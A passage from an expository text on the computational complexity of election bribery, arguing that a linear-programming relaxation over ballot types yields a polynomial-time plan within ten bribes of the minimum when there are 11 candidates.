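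Even if no axis fits, the covering program nearly solves the problem when there are few candidates. The briber can use one unknown for each kind of ballot, equal to the number of voters to bribe in that group, instead of one per voter. With 11 candidates, the program has ten constraints, one per rival. If we allow fractions, then at any corner of the region of possible solutions, all but at most ten unknowns are either zero or the size of their group, so at most ten are fractional. Rounding these up gives a whole number of voters to bribe in each group and still removes every surplus.

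The briber can find the smallest k for which the program with fractions needs at most k bribes. Fewer than k bribes cannot succeed, and k plus ten are always enough to cover the rounding. A computer can therefore find a successful plan in polynomial time that uses at most ten bribes more than the minimum, however many mavericks there are. In an electorate of 20,000, NP-completeness is then an obstacle only for a briber whose budget falls within those ten bribes.
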